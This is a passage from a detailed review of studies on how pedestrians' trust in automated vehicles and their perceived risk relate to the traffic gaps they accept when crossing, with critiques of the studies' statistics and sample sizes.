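|---|---|
| Errors | −0.53 |
| Positive behaviours | 0.51 |
| Lapses | −0.48 |
| Aggressive behaviours | −0.42 |
| Violations | −0.38 |
| Trust in automated trucks | −0.12 |

Errors alone share 28% of their variation with perceived risk, about twenty times as much as trust does. The risk ratings may mainly reflect how careful a person is. They may also reflect how careful the person wants to appear, since someone who wants to look responsible would deny bad habits, claim good ones and call the crossing dangerous.

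The correlations don't give much support to the liking explanation either. Trust in automated trucks correlated at 0.76 with trust in automated driving and at 0.77 with self-rated understanding of it, so one favourable attitude could lie behind all three. But trust in automated driving and self-rated understanding correlated with perceived risk at only −0.13 and −0.07, so any general liking for automated vehicles had little to do with how dangerous participants thought the crossing was.

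### An experiment that changed the driving

Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, tried to change trust by varying how virtual cars drove. Their 30 participants, 28 of them students, wore headsets and crossed a two-lane, one-way street by walking on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked them to carry numbered balls across the street, which took six crossings each time. Each participant met defensive, normal and aggressive cars, with and without traffic signals, in a balanced order. All the cars approached at 15.6 m/s (56 km/h), mostly with gaps of 3 s and sometimes 5 s.

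| | Defensive | Normal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the car reacted to a pedestrian | 50 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| Car's speed while a pedestrian waited to cross | 4 m/s | 7 m/s | 15.6 m/s |
| Distance from the pedestrian when stopped | 3 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Participants' average rating of aggressiveness, from 1 to 7 | 2.67 | 3.44 | 4.24 |
| Share of time spent looking at approaching cars | 25.0% | 18.1% | 13.4% |

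These settings are not quite consistent. At the stated maximum braking of 8 m/s², an aggressive car at full speed needs about 15 m to stop, but it reacted at 10 m and supposedly always stopped for a pedestrian on the road.

Participants rated their trust in the cars after each condition, giving an average of 5.68 out of 7. Trust was lower when participants considered the cars more aggressive (correlation −0.47). Ratings were about half a point higher at crossings with signals, where aggressive driving also reduced trust less.

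However, the researchers predicted trust from how aggressive each participant rated the cars, not from the assigned driving style. Participants rated trust and aggressiveness after the same crossings, so someone who disliked the cars might have rated them both aggressive and untrustworthy. The assigned driving style correlated with trust at only −0.08, compared with 0.33 for the presence of signals. Comparing each participant's ratings across the three styles might reveal a larger effect, but the signals provide the clearest evidence that the experiment changed trust.

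In the conditions where trust was higher, participants stepped into a lane when the car was closer. Each extra unit of trust went with a distance 32% shorter if the model used the natural logarithm of distance, or 58% shorter if it used base ten (coefficient −0.38). Jayaraman and colleagues don't state which they used. Participants also waited about 4 s longer when trust was higher, which the researchers suggest is because they felt less hurried.

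A simpler explanation for both results is that pedestrians at a signal wait for it to change and then walk in front of cars that have stopped a few metres away, whatever they think of the cars. Distance is also a poor measure of danger here, because a car 10 m away arrives in 2.5 s at 4 m/s but in 0.6 s at 15.6 m/s.

When trust was higher, participants also looked less at approaching cars while they crossed. The correlation was −0.34 for normal cars, −0.25 for aggressive cars and −0.23 for defensive cars, though the last was not statistically significant. Signals may partly explain this too, because people with a signal in their favour have less reason to watch the traffic. Participants looked most at the defensive cars, perhaps because cars that slow down early stay in view longer.

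The experiment can't test the proposed chain because participants did not rate perceived risk. They also rated their trust after crossing, so they may have trusted the cars because the cars had just stopped for them. The University of Michigan's *How can pedestrians trust autonomous vehicles*, a summary for the public, nevertheless reports that higher trust "caused" people to jaywalk more.

### An experiment that could settle the order

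To test whether trust affects perceived risk, researchers would have to change trust and keep everything else about the crossing the same. External displays and roadside signals change more than trust. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, surveyed 731 people online and found that such devices increased both trust and willingness to cross. A device that shows when it is safe to cross also shows what the vehicle will do, so crossing would look safer even to people whose trust hadn't changed.

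Researchers could instead show everyone the same virtual trucks, driving at a constant speed with gaps in random order, and change only what people read beforehand. Some would read that the trucks detect pedestrians reliably, and others that they sometimes miss them. A third group would read only that the trucks save fuel and lower prices. Half of each group would rate the risk of each gap before choosing whether to cross, and half afterwards. A fourth group would choose without rating anything, to show whether being asked about risk makes people more careful.

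| Comparison | If trust lowers perceived risk | If liking drives both | If people judge by hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable or unreliable detection | Reliable trucks seem less risky | Reliable trucks seem less risky if people like them more | No difference in ratings made before choosing |
| Fuel savings or no such text | No difference | Fuel-saving trucks seem less risky | No difference in ratings made before choosing |
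| Rating before or after choosing | Same link between risk and gap | Same link between risk and gap | Stronger link when people rate afterwards |

These comparisons don't show whether perceived risk affects the gap. To test that, researchers could tell some participants that the trucks have a soft front that reduces injuries. This should make them expect a less severe collision without changing their opinion of the sensors. If those participants accepted shorter gaps, perceived risk would have its own causal effect on the gap. The researchers would need to use virtual trucks and correct any false information afterwards, because people who believed it might take real risks on the road.

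The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the text about detection changed trust by one standard deviation and the truck survey's coefficients were true effects. If each person chose once, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level would require about 540 people per group for perceived risk and roughly 2,500 for the gap. Fewer people would be needed if each person judged many gaps.

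## Do other studies find that trust and perceived risk change crossing?

In large surveys, people who trust automated vehicles more say they are more willing to cross in front of them. In experiments with 20 to 60 people, where participants press a key, call out an answer or walk, the link between trust and crossing is weaker and less consistent. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments were too small to detect an effect the size of the truck survey's.

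### Asking people what they would do

In *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles*, Zhao and colleagues (2022) surveyed 493 people in Australia online about crossing in risky situations. They used the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention depends on their attitude to an action, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. All three were associated with a stronger intention to cross, as was trust.

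For *Impact of risk perception and trust in autonomous vehicles on pedestrian crossing*, Feng and colleagues (2024) surveyed 589 people online using videos. According to Ye and colleagues, people with more trust were more willing to cross, and those who perceived more risk were more cautious. Feng and colleagues estimated attitudes and crossing choices together in one model, much as structural equation modelling does.

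Motamedi and colleagues surveyed 212 people, mostly in the US, who had very little experience of automated vehicles (1.67 on a scale from 1 to 5). Participants watched a two-minute introduction to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere, then rated 33 statements. They did not judge any gaps. Trust and perceived safety each had a correlation of 0.83 with the intention to cross. In the truck survey, trust had almost no correlation (about −0.01) with the gap people took.

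Correlations as high as 0.83 suggest that the statements measure much the same thing. A common test requires an attitude to account for more of the variation in its own statements than it shares with any other attitude. Motamedi and colleagues write that their survey met this standard, but by their figures trust narrowly fails it, accounting for 69% of the variation in its own statements and sharing 71% (0.845²) with perceived safety. Trusting the vehicle and feeling safe in front of it were almost the same attitude among their participants, so the survey can't show whether one affects the other.

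In Motamedi and colleagues' model, trust could affect intention to cross only through attitude, perceived control or attention to what other pedestrians do. Only the route through attitude was significant, with an effect of 0.21 × 0.65, or 0.14 of a standard deviation. Perceived safety had an effect of 0.44 through attitude and control, about three times as large. That ratio is uncertain because trust and perceived safety were so closely correlated that the model could hardly separate their effects. Motamedi and colleagues conclude that trust shapes general attitudes but may not directly affect a decision at the kerb.

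### Trust in small experiments

Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker (2020) recruited 60 volunteers on a university campus in Delft for *Pedestrians’ road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles*. Each sat at a computer and pressed a key to send a figure across a 3.5 m lane to catch a train. Black cars were automated, and cars in other colours had human drivers. All the cars approached at 40 km/h and were 3, 5 or 7 s away when the figure reached the kerb. In the first of two experiments, each person completed 15 trials. They crossed before the car had stopped or passed in 33% of the 3 s trials, 76% of the 5 s trials and 92% of the 7 s trials.

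Ye and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who trust automated vehicles are more willing to cross, but that result depends on how Razmi Rad and colleagues treated each person's repeated choices. When they gave each participant a separate value of *a* in the logistic formula, called a random intercept, their model predicted 85% of the choices correctly, and neither trust nor a habit of breaking traffic rules had a significant effect. Without the random intercepts, the model predicted 80% correctly, and both effects were significant.

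They give weight to the second version, partly because its statistical fit criteria were slightly better. But without the intercepts, the calculation treats the 900 choices as if they came from 900 people, when only 60 people rated their trust. If a fifth of the variation in choices comes from lasting differences between people, the true standard error for trust is nearly twice what the simpler model gives (√(1 + 14 × 0.2) ≈ 1.95), and a result that looks just significant at p = 0.05 really has a p of about 0.3. The second experiment, in which every car was automated, had the same problem. Familiarity with driverless vehicles remained significant in both versions.

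The trust score also has the same flaw as Motamedi and colleagues' definition of trust, because one of its three statements was about being willing to cross in front of a car whose driver was reading or asleep.

Nuñez Velasco, Farah and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Studying pedestrians’ crossing behavior when interacting with automated vehicles using virtual reality* (2019). Their 55 participants, aged 21 to 37, wore headsets and watched 32 short clips of an automated shuttle or an ordinary car approaching at 10 or 20 km/h. Each clip stopped when the vehicle was 2 or 4 s away, and participants said whether they would cross. The 32 people who recognised the shuttle as automated trusted automated vehicles more than the others (5.1 against 4.3 out of 7), but they chose to cross in 52% of trials, compared with 59% for the others.

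People with more trust were still more likely to cross. With recognition of the shuttle held constant, each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of crossing by about 1.3 or 1.4, while recognising the shuttle multiplied them by 0.53. People who recognised it scored 0.8 points higher on trust, which offset only part of that reduction. The evidence for the link between trust and crossing is weak, with a p-value of 0.02 when the model measures gaps in seconds and 0.06 when it measures them in metres. The published figures are also inconsistent, because the table reports the p-value of 0.02 beside an odds ratio whose confidence interval, 0.99 to 1.73, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

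The logistic formula converts these coefficients into seconds. Increasing the gap from 2 s to 4 s raised a + b × g by 1.26, so b is 0.63. One standard deviation more trust (1.08 points) raised it by 0.33 × 1.08, or 0.36, which shortens the critical gap by 0.36 ÷ 0.63, or about 0.6 s. This is about five times the truck survey's estimate of 0.11 s, but the two are compatible, because uncertainty in the trust coefficient alone gives a range of 0.1 s to 1 s.

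In 2021 Nuñez Velasco, Lee and colleagues asked 20 people in headsets to cross a virtual lane between two vehicles, 3.5 or 5.5 s apart. The second vehicle was automated and had an attentive driver, a distracted one or none. It stopped 2.5 m short of the crossing in half the trials and otherwise continued at 30 km/h. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *In a Simulation, Pedestrians Crossing the Road* (2022), the gap and whether the vehicle yielded influenced crossing most. Participants also answered questions about trust, but the department doesn't list trust among the influences.

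### Feeling unsafe and crossing anyway

In the 2021 experiment, people perceived significantly less risk when the driver looked attentive, but the vehicle's movement had the most influence on crossing. In the 2019 experiment, the type of vehicle also changed perceived risk, but it did not significantly change how often people chose to cross.

*Pedestrians safety perception and crossing behaviors in narrow urban streets* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that perceived risk affected how people crossed. The researchers built 35 virtual versions of a residential street 8 m wide, varying six features such as obstacles that block the view, and tested 200 people. Obstacles made a crash seem more likely, and signs painted on the road made it seem less likely. Because the researchers set these features, the differences in perceived risk don't come only from some people being more cautious than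 others.

Kwon and colleagues found that people who perceived more risk took longer to set off and then crossed faster. They measured waiting and walking, not accepted gaps, and their abstract doesn't mention automated vehicles. Their result suggests that someone who feels at risk may change how they cross as well as when. In the worked crossing, walking at 1.6 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s would add 0.7 s to the safety margin, so a nervous pedestrian who hesitates for 0.6 s could finish with about the same margin as a confident one.

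In the pod experiment, Woodman and colleagues found that people felt less safe yet accepted shorter gaps. Participants saw platoons pass along a road with a pavement and through a shared space with no kerb or markings. After each platoon, they said whether they would cross between the pods and rated how safe they felt. The table leaves out the 2 s gaps, which everyone refused, and each percentage is based on 112 answers.

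| Gap between pods | Accepted on the road | Accepted in the shared space |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 25% | 46% |
| 4 s | 49% | 63% |
| 5 s | 63% | 71% |

The critical gap, estimated by linear interpolation, fell from about 4.1 s on the road to 3.2 s in the shared space. People also felt less safe in the shared space, with average ratings falling from 4.53 to 4.06 out of 5. If feeling less safe makes people want longer gaps, the critical gap should have risen.

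The contradiction arises because Woodman and colleagues asked "Do you feel safe with the pods passing at this speed and distance?", which concerns standing near the pods rather than crossing between them. In interviews, several participants said that without a pavement they had no boundary between themselves and the pods, and that the far side seemed safer. Where they stood felt riskier, so crossing became more attractive. In the proposed chain, perceived risk has to mean the danger of crossing, which a pedestrian probably weighs against the danger of staying put.

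In answer to the same question, participants said they felt less safe as the pods went faster, but on the road they accepted 53 of 112 gaps at 16 km/h and only 17 at 1 km/h. At 1 km/h, a 5 s gap is just 1.4 m long, and participants probably refused it because they had so little room to walk through.

Practice may also explain some of the extra boldness in the shared space. Participants saw the road scenes before the break and the shared space after it, so by then they had watched 16 platoons pass without incident. Practice would not explain why they felt less safe in the shared space, though.

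Hulse's *Pedestrians perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing* discusses a disputed theory that everyone has a preferred level of risk. When something makes an action seem safer than that level, people take more chances to gain a benefit, such as arriving sooner. Under this theory, pedestrians would accept shorter gaps in front of vehicles that seem safe. The theory fits Woodman and colleagues' interviews in one respect, since participants made very different choices but none thought their own put them at undue risk.

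### How many people a study needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a correlation r, the number of people needed is approximately

n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. A correlation of 0.11, about the size of the truck survey's total effect of trust, has a z of 0.1104, so detecting it reliably requires about 650 people. With 60 people, the smallest z that a study can reliably detect is 2.80 ÷ √57, or 0.37, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, roughly three times the 0.11 above.

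| Study | People | How they responded | Link between trust and crossing | Weakest correlation detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 experiment, as summarised by the U.S. Department of Transportation | 20 | crossing in a headset | none listed | 0.59 | 7% |
| Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) | 55 | spoken answer | positive, p from 0.02 to 0.06 | 0.37 | 13% |
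| Razmi Rad and colleagues | 60 | key press | significant only without random intercepts | 0.35 | 13% |
| Motamedi and colleagues | 212 | questionnaire | positive, through attitude | 0.19 | 36% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 493 | questionnaire | positive | 0.13 | 69% |
| Feng and colleagues | 589 | online video and questionnaire | positive | 0.12 | 76% |

The last two columns treat each study as a single correlation with one outcome per person, so they are approximate.

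A null result from a small study is very weak evidence against a correlation of 0.11. With 60 people, the chance of a null result is 87% if the true correlation is 0.11 and 95% if there is no correlation. With 650 people, those chances are 20% and 95%, so a null result would be substantial evidence against the correlation.

Small studies can rule out only large effects. If the correlation between trust and the accepted gap is exactly zero in a sample of 60 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.25 to 0.25. The standard deviation of the gap in the truck survey is 1.43 s, so one standard deviation more trust could still shorten the gap by up to 0.36 s, a third of the safety margin in the worked crossing. With 20 people, the interval runs from −0.44 to 0.44, and the gap could shorten by up to 0.6 s.

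Significant results from small samples, by contrast, tend to overstate the effect. In a sample of 60, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is 0.11, every significant result will be at least twice that size. This may be why the 2019 headset experiment implies a reduction of 0.6 s and the truck survey only 0.11 s.

Testing the same people many times makes a correlation easier to detect, but only to a limited extent. In the 2019 experiment, about 22% of the variation in choices came from lasting differences between participants. Averaging each person's 32 choices would raise that share to about 90%. If one button press in the truck survey was as unpredictable as one spoken answer in Delft, a correlation of 0.11 with a single choice would become about 0.22 with the average of 32. Detecting it would then take about 160 people instead of 650,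 still nearly three times as many as Nuñez Velasco and colleagues had.

Controlling for people's habits matters even more. A study that measured only trust and the gap would need almost 80,000 people to detect a correlation as small as the truck survey's, which was −0.01 without controls.

### Stated intentions, general trust and yielding

Sample size may not be the only reason for the split. People in the questionnaire surveys reported both their trust and their intentions, and most people try to give consistent answers. The correlation was 0.83 when both were measured with rated statements and close to zero when people pressed a button in front of approaching trucks. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues describe a similar contrast in a real-road experiment by Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues, where participants said that the driver's behaviour and the vehicle's appearance affected their decision,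 but the gaps they accepted did not differ significantly.

Stated intentions can't account for the whole pattern. In the treadmill experiment with virtual cars, people actually walked, and they stepped out closer to the cars when they trusted the cars more, although traffic signals may explain that. The studies that measured action also had the smallest samples, so nobody can separate the effect of walking from the effect of having few participants. A fairer test would have several hundred people state which gaps they would take and then cross.

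General trust may also be a poor measure of trust in a particular vehicle. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that people who recognised the shuttle knew the limits of current vehicles but were thinking of future ones when they rated their trust. This would explain how someone could score high on trust and still wait. In the truck survey, trust in automated driving and trust in automated trucks correlated at 0.76, so asking about a narrower category made little difference. But neither scale measured trust in the vehicle in front of the participant.

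Trust in a particular vehicle can change within seconds. Participants in Woodman and colleagues' study said they trusted the pods more once the first had passed, and they became more willing to accept the later gaps in the same platoon. A questionnaire about automated vehicles in general can't measure that change.

People who score high on general scales of trust in automation may also simply be bolder or more optimistic, and so readier to step out in front of any vehicle. If trust works by making pedestrians expect an automated vehicle to behave safely, it should matter less when a person is driving. But a quarter of the clips in the 2019 experiment showed an ordinary car, and the trust coefficient applies to those clips as well. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues found no significant interactions between the effects in their model, though a sample of 55 people would be too small to detect a modest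 difference. Razmi Rad and colleagues likewise combined trials with automated and human-driven cars in their first experiment.

The effect of trust should also depend on whether the vehicle might yield, and should be strongest when it might but has not yet begun to slow down. If the vehicle is visibly braking, pedestrians can rely on what they see. If it never slows, as with the trucks and the pods, pedestrians who take a short gap can trust it only to brake in an emergency.

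The studies don't divide neatly by whether the vehicles yielded. The 2021 experiment included vehicles that yielded, and trust isn't among the influences listed. The pods never yielded, yet some participants still relied on trust. Asked whether the lack of a driver had affected their choices, 58% said no, 27% said it made them more likely to cross because they trusted a pod more than a human driver to stop, and 15% said it made them less likely because they trusted a human more. An average over the whole group would hide much of this because the two minorities reported opposite effects.

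Razmi Rad and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing yielding. In half the trials, a red light showed that the automated car did not intend to stop, although it would brake if someone stepped out. Participants made it stop in 45% of those trials. People who said they often broke traffic rules did this more often, but the researchers report no effect of trust. Participants had 17 crashes in the experiment's 720 trials, 14 of them at a zebra crossing when the car was 3 s away. Razmi Rad and colleagues think these people expected the car to give way because they had priority there, and stepped out too late for it to stop.

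## Do pedestrians accept shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones?

When automated and human-driven vehicles drive the same way, pedestrians seem to accept about the same gaps in front of both. They cross more readily in front of automated vehicles when they have good reason to think those vehicles will stop. Comparing the two kinds of vehicle is separate from comparing more and less trusting people, because a whole group could accept shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles however much its members differ in trust.

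### Why people might step out sooner

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Today pedestrians usually give way, even where they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, who might be drunk or distracted. An automated vehicle is neither, and its makers will program it to avoid collisions, so pedestrians who know this can step out and make it stop.

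In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) adds the condition that the car must have enough room to brake. Suppose a car at 50 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry road and its software takes half a second to react. It travels 7 m before braking and 12 m while braking, so a pedestrian could step out when it was 19 m, or 1.4 s, away. The pedestrian in the worked crossing accepted 4 s. If people fully exploited automated vehicles, accepted gaps could fall by more than half.

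*Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) illustrates the argument with invented numerical payoffs for a pedestrian who gains a little by going first and loses a lot in a crash.

| Pedestrian's choice | Vehicle yields | Vehicle keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 1 | −1,000 |
| Wait | −1 | −1 |

If p is the chance that the vehicle yields, walking is the better choice when

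p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1,000 > −1

which means that p must exceed 99.8%. A pedestrian who thinks 99% of drivers would stop should wait, and one who thinks 99.9% of automated vehicles would stop should walk. Trust enters the calculation as p, so a tiny difference in trust can reverse the decision. The table applies only to gaps too short to cross unless the vehicle slows.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued more generally in 1975 that people offset the benefits of safety measures by behaving less carefully, which researchers call risk compensation. Gerald Wilde's theory of a preferred level of risk, mentioned earlier in connection with the pods, is a stronger version. Suppose a pedestrian who usually accepts a 4 s gap believes that an automated car's braking would add 1 s to the safety margin. Under Peltzman's argument, the pedestrian might accept 3.5 s and keep half of the added safety. Under Wilde's,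 the pedestrian would accept 3 s and have the same margin as before. Hulse notes that researchers dispute both theories, particularly Wilde's.

Both arguments hold only if pedestrians can recognise an automated vehicle and believe that it is safer. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell*, Millard-Ball accepts that people may be unable to tell which cars are automated until such cars are more common, and may wait until they are sure a car has seen them. Pedestrians also may not believe that automated vehicles are safer. Before a trial of driverless pods in Greenwich, London, Hulse surveyed 267 people who lived or worked there. They rated the risk to pedestrians about the same around automated and human-driven vehicles (p = 0.54).

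### Why people might wait for a longer gap

Pedestrians who can't look to a driver for confirmation may prefer to let the vehicle pass. In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) had 24 people encounter an ordinary car and a seemingly automated one in a car park. Participants felt significantly less safe in front of the automated car when it had no external display. This might have been because of the automation itself, or because the person in the driver's seat was visibly not driving.

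In *Autonomy bias*, Gill, Bigazzi and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of describing a car as self-driving. They showed 1,133 people in British Columbia eight short clips of pedestrians and cars at crosswalks without signals. All the cars had human drivers, but the researchers told each participant that a random half of the clips showed self-driving vehicles. Participants rated how well the car yielded and how safe and comfortable the pedestrian was.

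The self-driving label lowered the ratings slightly. Gill and colleagues estimate that self-driving vehicles would have to allow 0.4 s more passing time at crosswalks for the average person to feel as comfortable as with a human driver, and 3.7 s more to satisfy 85% of people. The second figure is much larger because people's preferences vary widely. If those preferences follow a normal distribution, about 45% of people would need no extra time, and many of them would be more comfortable with the self-driving vehicle.

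As in the pod experiment, the average hides opposite effects on different people. But Gill and colleagues' participants were judging someone else's crossing, and a person whose comfort judgment shifts by 0.4 s won't necessarily wait for a gap 0.4 s longer.

### The same driving with a different driver

Rodríguez Palmeiro and colleagues (2018), in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles*, tested 24 people on a closed road in Delft. In one condition, a driver drove the car by hand. In the others, the passenger controlled it with a joystick while the person in the driver's seat pretended to drive or pretended not to. Rodríguez Palmeiro's master's thesis on the experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and Wizard of Oz automated vehicles* (2017), describes the procedure. Participants turned to face the road when the car was 70 m away and doing 25 km/h. They stepped forward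 at the first moment they would have crossed and back at the last. The car slowed to 10–15 km/h about 20 m away, then either stopped or drove on.

The critical gap in this study is the time between a person's step back and the car's arrival.

| What participants saw | How the car was controlled | Average critical gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | by hand | 5.74 s |
| Ordinary car with an attentive "driver" | joystick | 6.17 s |
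| "Driver" reading a newspaper | joystick | 6.13 s |
| "Self-driving" signs on hood and door | joystick | 6.14 s |
| "Self-driving" sign on the roof | joystick | 6.44 s |

The critical gap hardly depended on whether anyone seemed to be driving. It was 6.17 s for the ordinary-looking car that the passenger drove by joystick, and averaged 6.24 s for the three apparently automated versions, which went at the same speed. People wanted about half a second more in front of the apparently automated cars than in front of the hand-driven car, but the differences were not statistically significant. That comparison is also less fair because the hand-driven car went faster, and pedestrians generally accept shorter time gaps in front of faster cars. The critical gap did not differ significantly between more and less trusting participants.

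The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The critical gaps had a standard deviation of about 2 s, so even if each person's answers for two vehicles correlated at 0.8, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±0.5 s. Only about half the participants thought the car was ever driving itself, which would also dilute any effect.

Dey, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian road-crossing willingness as a function of vehicle automation*, avoided the problem of disbelief by telling participants who or what was driving. Sixty people watched videos of a BMW 3 Series or a Renault Twizy, a tiny, futuristic-looking electric car, and indicated whether they would cross when it was at distances from 45 m to 1.5 m. What they were told about the driver made no significant difference at any distance. Their willingness to cross depended most on whether the car was slowing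 down. When the car's movement didn't make clear whether it would yield, people were less willing to cross in front of the Twizy, which they also found easier to believe was automated.

As Gill and colleagues point out, each person in Dey's experiment saw only automated or only human-driven vehicles. If the groups were equal in size, 30 people judged each kind of vehicle, and an experiment that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Dey's null result is therefore compatible with the small average effect that Gill and colleagues found in a much larger sample.

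Tests with a real shuttle produced a similar result. The German science news service idw reported preliminary findings from Chemnitz in October, in *How Should Automated Vehicles Interact with Pedestrians?* (2026). Researchers from the technical universities of Chemnitz and Berlin simulated three operating modes: automated, driven by someone on board, and driven remotely. The mode had no significant effect on how people experienced the encounter. Perceived safety and comfort fell slightly as the shuttle went faster. These findings cover people's ratings, so they don't yet show whether pedestrians accepted the same gap in all three modes.

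### When the vehicles drive differently

In many experiments, automated vehicles yield to pedestrians more readily than human-driven ones do. In a 2021 experiment, 30 people aged 21 to 39 and 30 aged 68 to 81 walked across a virtual two-way street. The automated cars were easy to recognise and always stopped for participants, while the ordinary cars never did. The cars approached at 30 or 50 km/h, with gaps of 1 to 5 s.

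Participants were more likely to cross in short gaps when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far lane. This combination also led to the most collisions. Since the automated cars always stopped, the danger came from the human-driven car. People apparently took the automated car's stopping as a sign that they could cross the whole street, and older participants did so much more than younger ones.

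The same participants also hesitated when automated cars approached in both lanes. They started later and took longer to cross, especially the younger ones and when a car braked suddenly at close range. Both the bolder crossing and the hesitation were responses to how the automated cars drove. The experiment can't show how people would have crossed if human drivers had been equally considerate.

KC, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *An empirical investigation of Pedestrians’ crossing behaviors and trust*, found more encouraging results on a virtual high-speed arterial road. Across 336 crossings by 56 adults, people waited less at the kerb and in the median, crossed faster, and had longer safety margins and fewer crashes with automated vehicles than with human-driven ones. They rated automated vehicles as more predictable and reliable, but expressed more confidence in human-driven ones.

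Shorter waits usually mean that people took an earlier and often shorter gap, which should reduce the safety margin. Faster walking or vehicles slowing down for people could offset some of the loss. The study's abstract doesn't give the vehicles' yielding rules. If the automated vehicles braked earlier or more often, the result shows the benefit of cautious driving. It would be much stronger evidence that automation itself changes how people cross if both kinds of vehicle followed the same rules.

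Hulse observed driverless pods in Greenwich in 2018, carrying passengers and a steward through a space shared with pedestrians and cyclists. At a T-junction with no marked crossing, 89% of 66 pedestrians did not wait for the approaching pod, compared with 60–65% in earlier studies of ordinary traffic. But only 48% of the 66 crossed in front of the pod, while 41% walked behind it.

Of the pedestrians who crossed in front of an automated pod, 53% did so when it was no more than 10 m away, which is a gap of at most 2.4 s at the pods' speed of 4.17 m/s (about 15 km/h). People more often take gaps of at least 3 s in front of ordinary vehicles. The shorter gaps could reflect boldness towards the pods, but pedestrians may take similar gaps in front of any vehicle at 15 km/h.

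People were more deferential away from the junction, where 95% moved aside when a pod approached head-on. One man played chicken, forcing a pod to follow him slowly before he let it through with a rude gesture. The observations can't show whether people were bolder or more cautious than they would have been around human-driven vehicles, because none used the space for comparison. Hulse is therefore too firm in concluding that Millard-Ball's prediction was not borne out because people did not feel safer around automated vehicles and seemed cautious once they had started to cross.

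### The pizza delivery experiment

Şahin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of automation from the effect of how likely a vehicle is to stop. Their 36 participants, with an average age of 25, wore headsets and crossed a virtual street to deliver pizzas. After one wave of cars passed, participants could cross in a gap of about 3 s before a second wave or wait until that wave had gone.

The first car of the second wave was either automated or human-driven. Automated cars always yielded as soon as someone stepped into the road, and showed a blue light as they slowed. Participants could use a hand gesture and a button press to ask a human driver to stop. Half the drivers flashed their headlights and stopped, and the rest drove on. The researchers had told participants that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not. During training, participants experienced being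 hit, and the researchers falsely told them that a fatal crash would end the experiment and cost them their bonus.

Participants earned one point for each delivery, or two if they made it within a time limit. In half the conditions, anyone who waited would miss the limit. The researchers also varied who else was on the street: nobody, a police officer, a mother and child who waited, or a person who walked out and stopped the traffic.

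Participants crossed ahead of the second wave in 71.4% of trials with an automated car and 57.4% of those with a human-driven one. The published analyses give very different odds ratios because they count the human-driven trials differently. The first row of the table is a simple calculation from those two percentages.

| Comparison | Trials | Crossed, automated | Crossed, human-driven | Odds ratio |
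|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crossings | 860 | 71% | 57% | 1.9 |
| Human-driven crossings count only if the person hadn't signalled | 860 | 73% | 26% | 7.61 |
| Crash risk held equal | 524 | 71% | 72% | 0.97 |

The 7.61 figure comes from comparing stepping out in front of a car that is certain to stop with stepping out in front of one that may not. This is a good test of Millard-Ball's argument, and the result supports it. To hold the risk equal, Şahin and colleagues kept only the human-driven trials in which the driver had agreed to stop, or would have agreed if asked. The difference between the vehicles then disappeared.

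The estimate of 0.97 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 1.45. The experiment didn't vary the gap, but if acceptance rose with gap size as steeply as in the earlier invented example, that interval would correspond to a change in the critical gap of no more than about 0.3 s either way. An odds ratio of 7.61 would correspond to a critical gap about 1.4 s shorter. The two effects differ so much in size that the conclusion holds even if this conversion is rough.

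The equal-risk comparison may be slightly biased, because participants' own choices partly determined which trials it included. Based on the published percentages, it kept about 170 human-driven trials in which the participant persuaded the driver to stop and then crossed, and about 65 in which the driver would have stopped but the participant waited. It left out about 160 trials in which people walked out without signalling, the boldest behaviour in the experiment. Some of those drivers would have stopped too, and including those trials would raise the share of people who crossed in front of human-driven cars above 72%. The equal-risk analysis may therefore slightly understate how cautious people were in front of automated cars.

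The equal-risk trials in which participants were alone on the street offer some support for that possibility. In those trials, the odds of crossing in front of an automated car were 0.38 times those for a human-driven car, a statistically significant difference. A flash of headlights in reply to a gesture may reassure people more than a general promise that automated cars stop. But the result comes from one of several subgroups in a small sample, so it could easily be due to chance.

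Participants did not always exploit the automated cars; they waited in 29% of those trials. In the unhurried trials they gained nothing by crossing early, and a police officer's presence reduced crossing in front of both kinds of car, from 38% when participants were alone to 16%. The simplest version of the chicken argument leaves out such reasons to wait. But participants were playing for a few points in a game they rated poorly for realism, and a crash could not hurt them, so real pedestrians might be less willing to rely on a car to stop.

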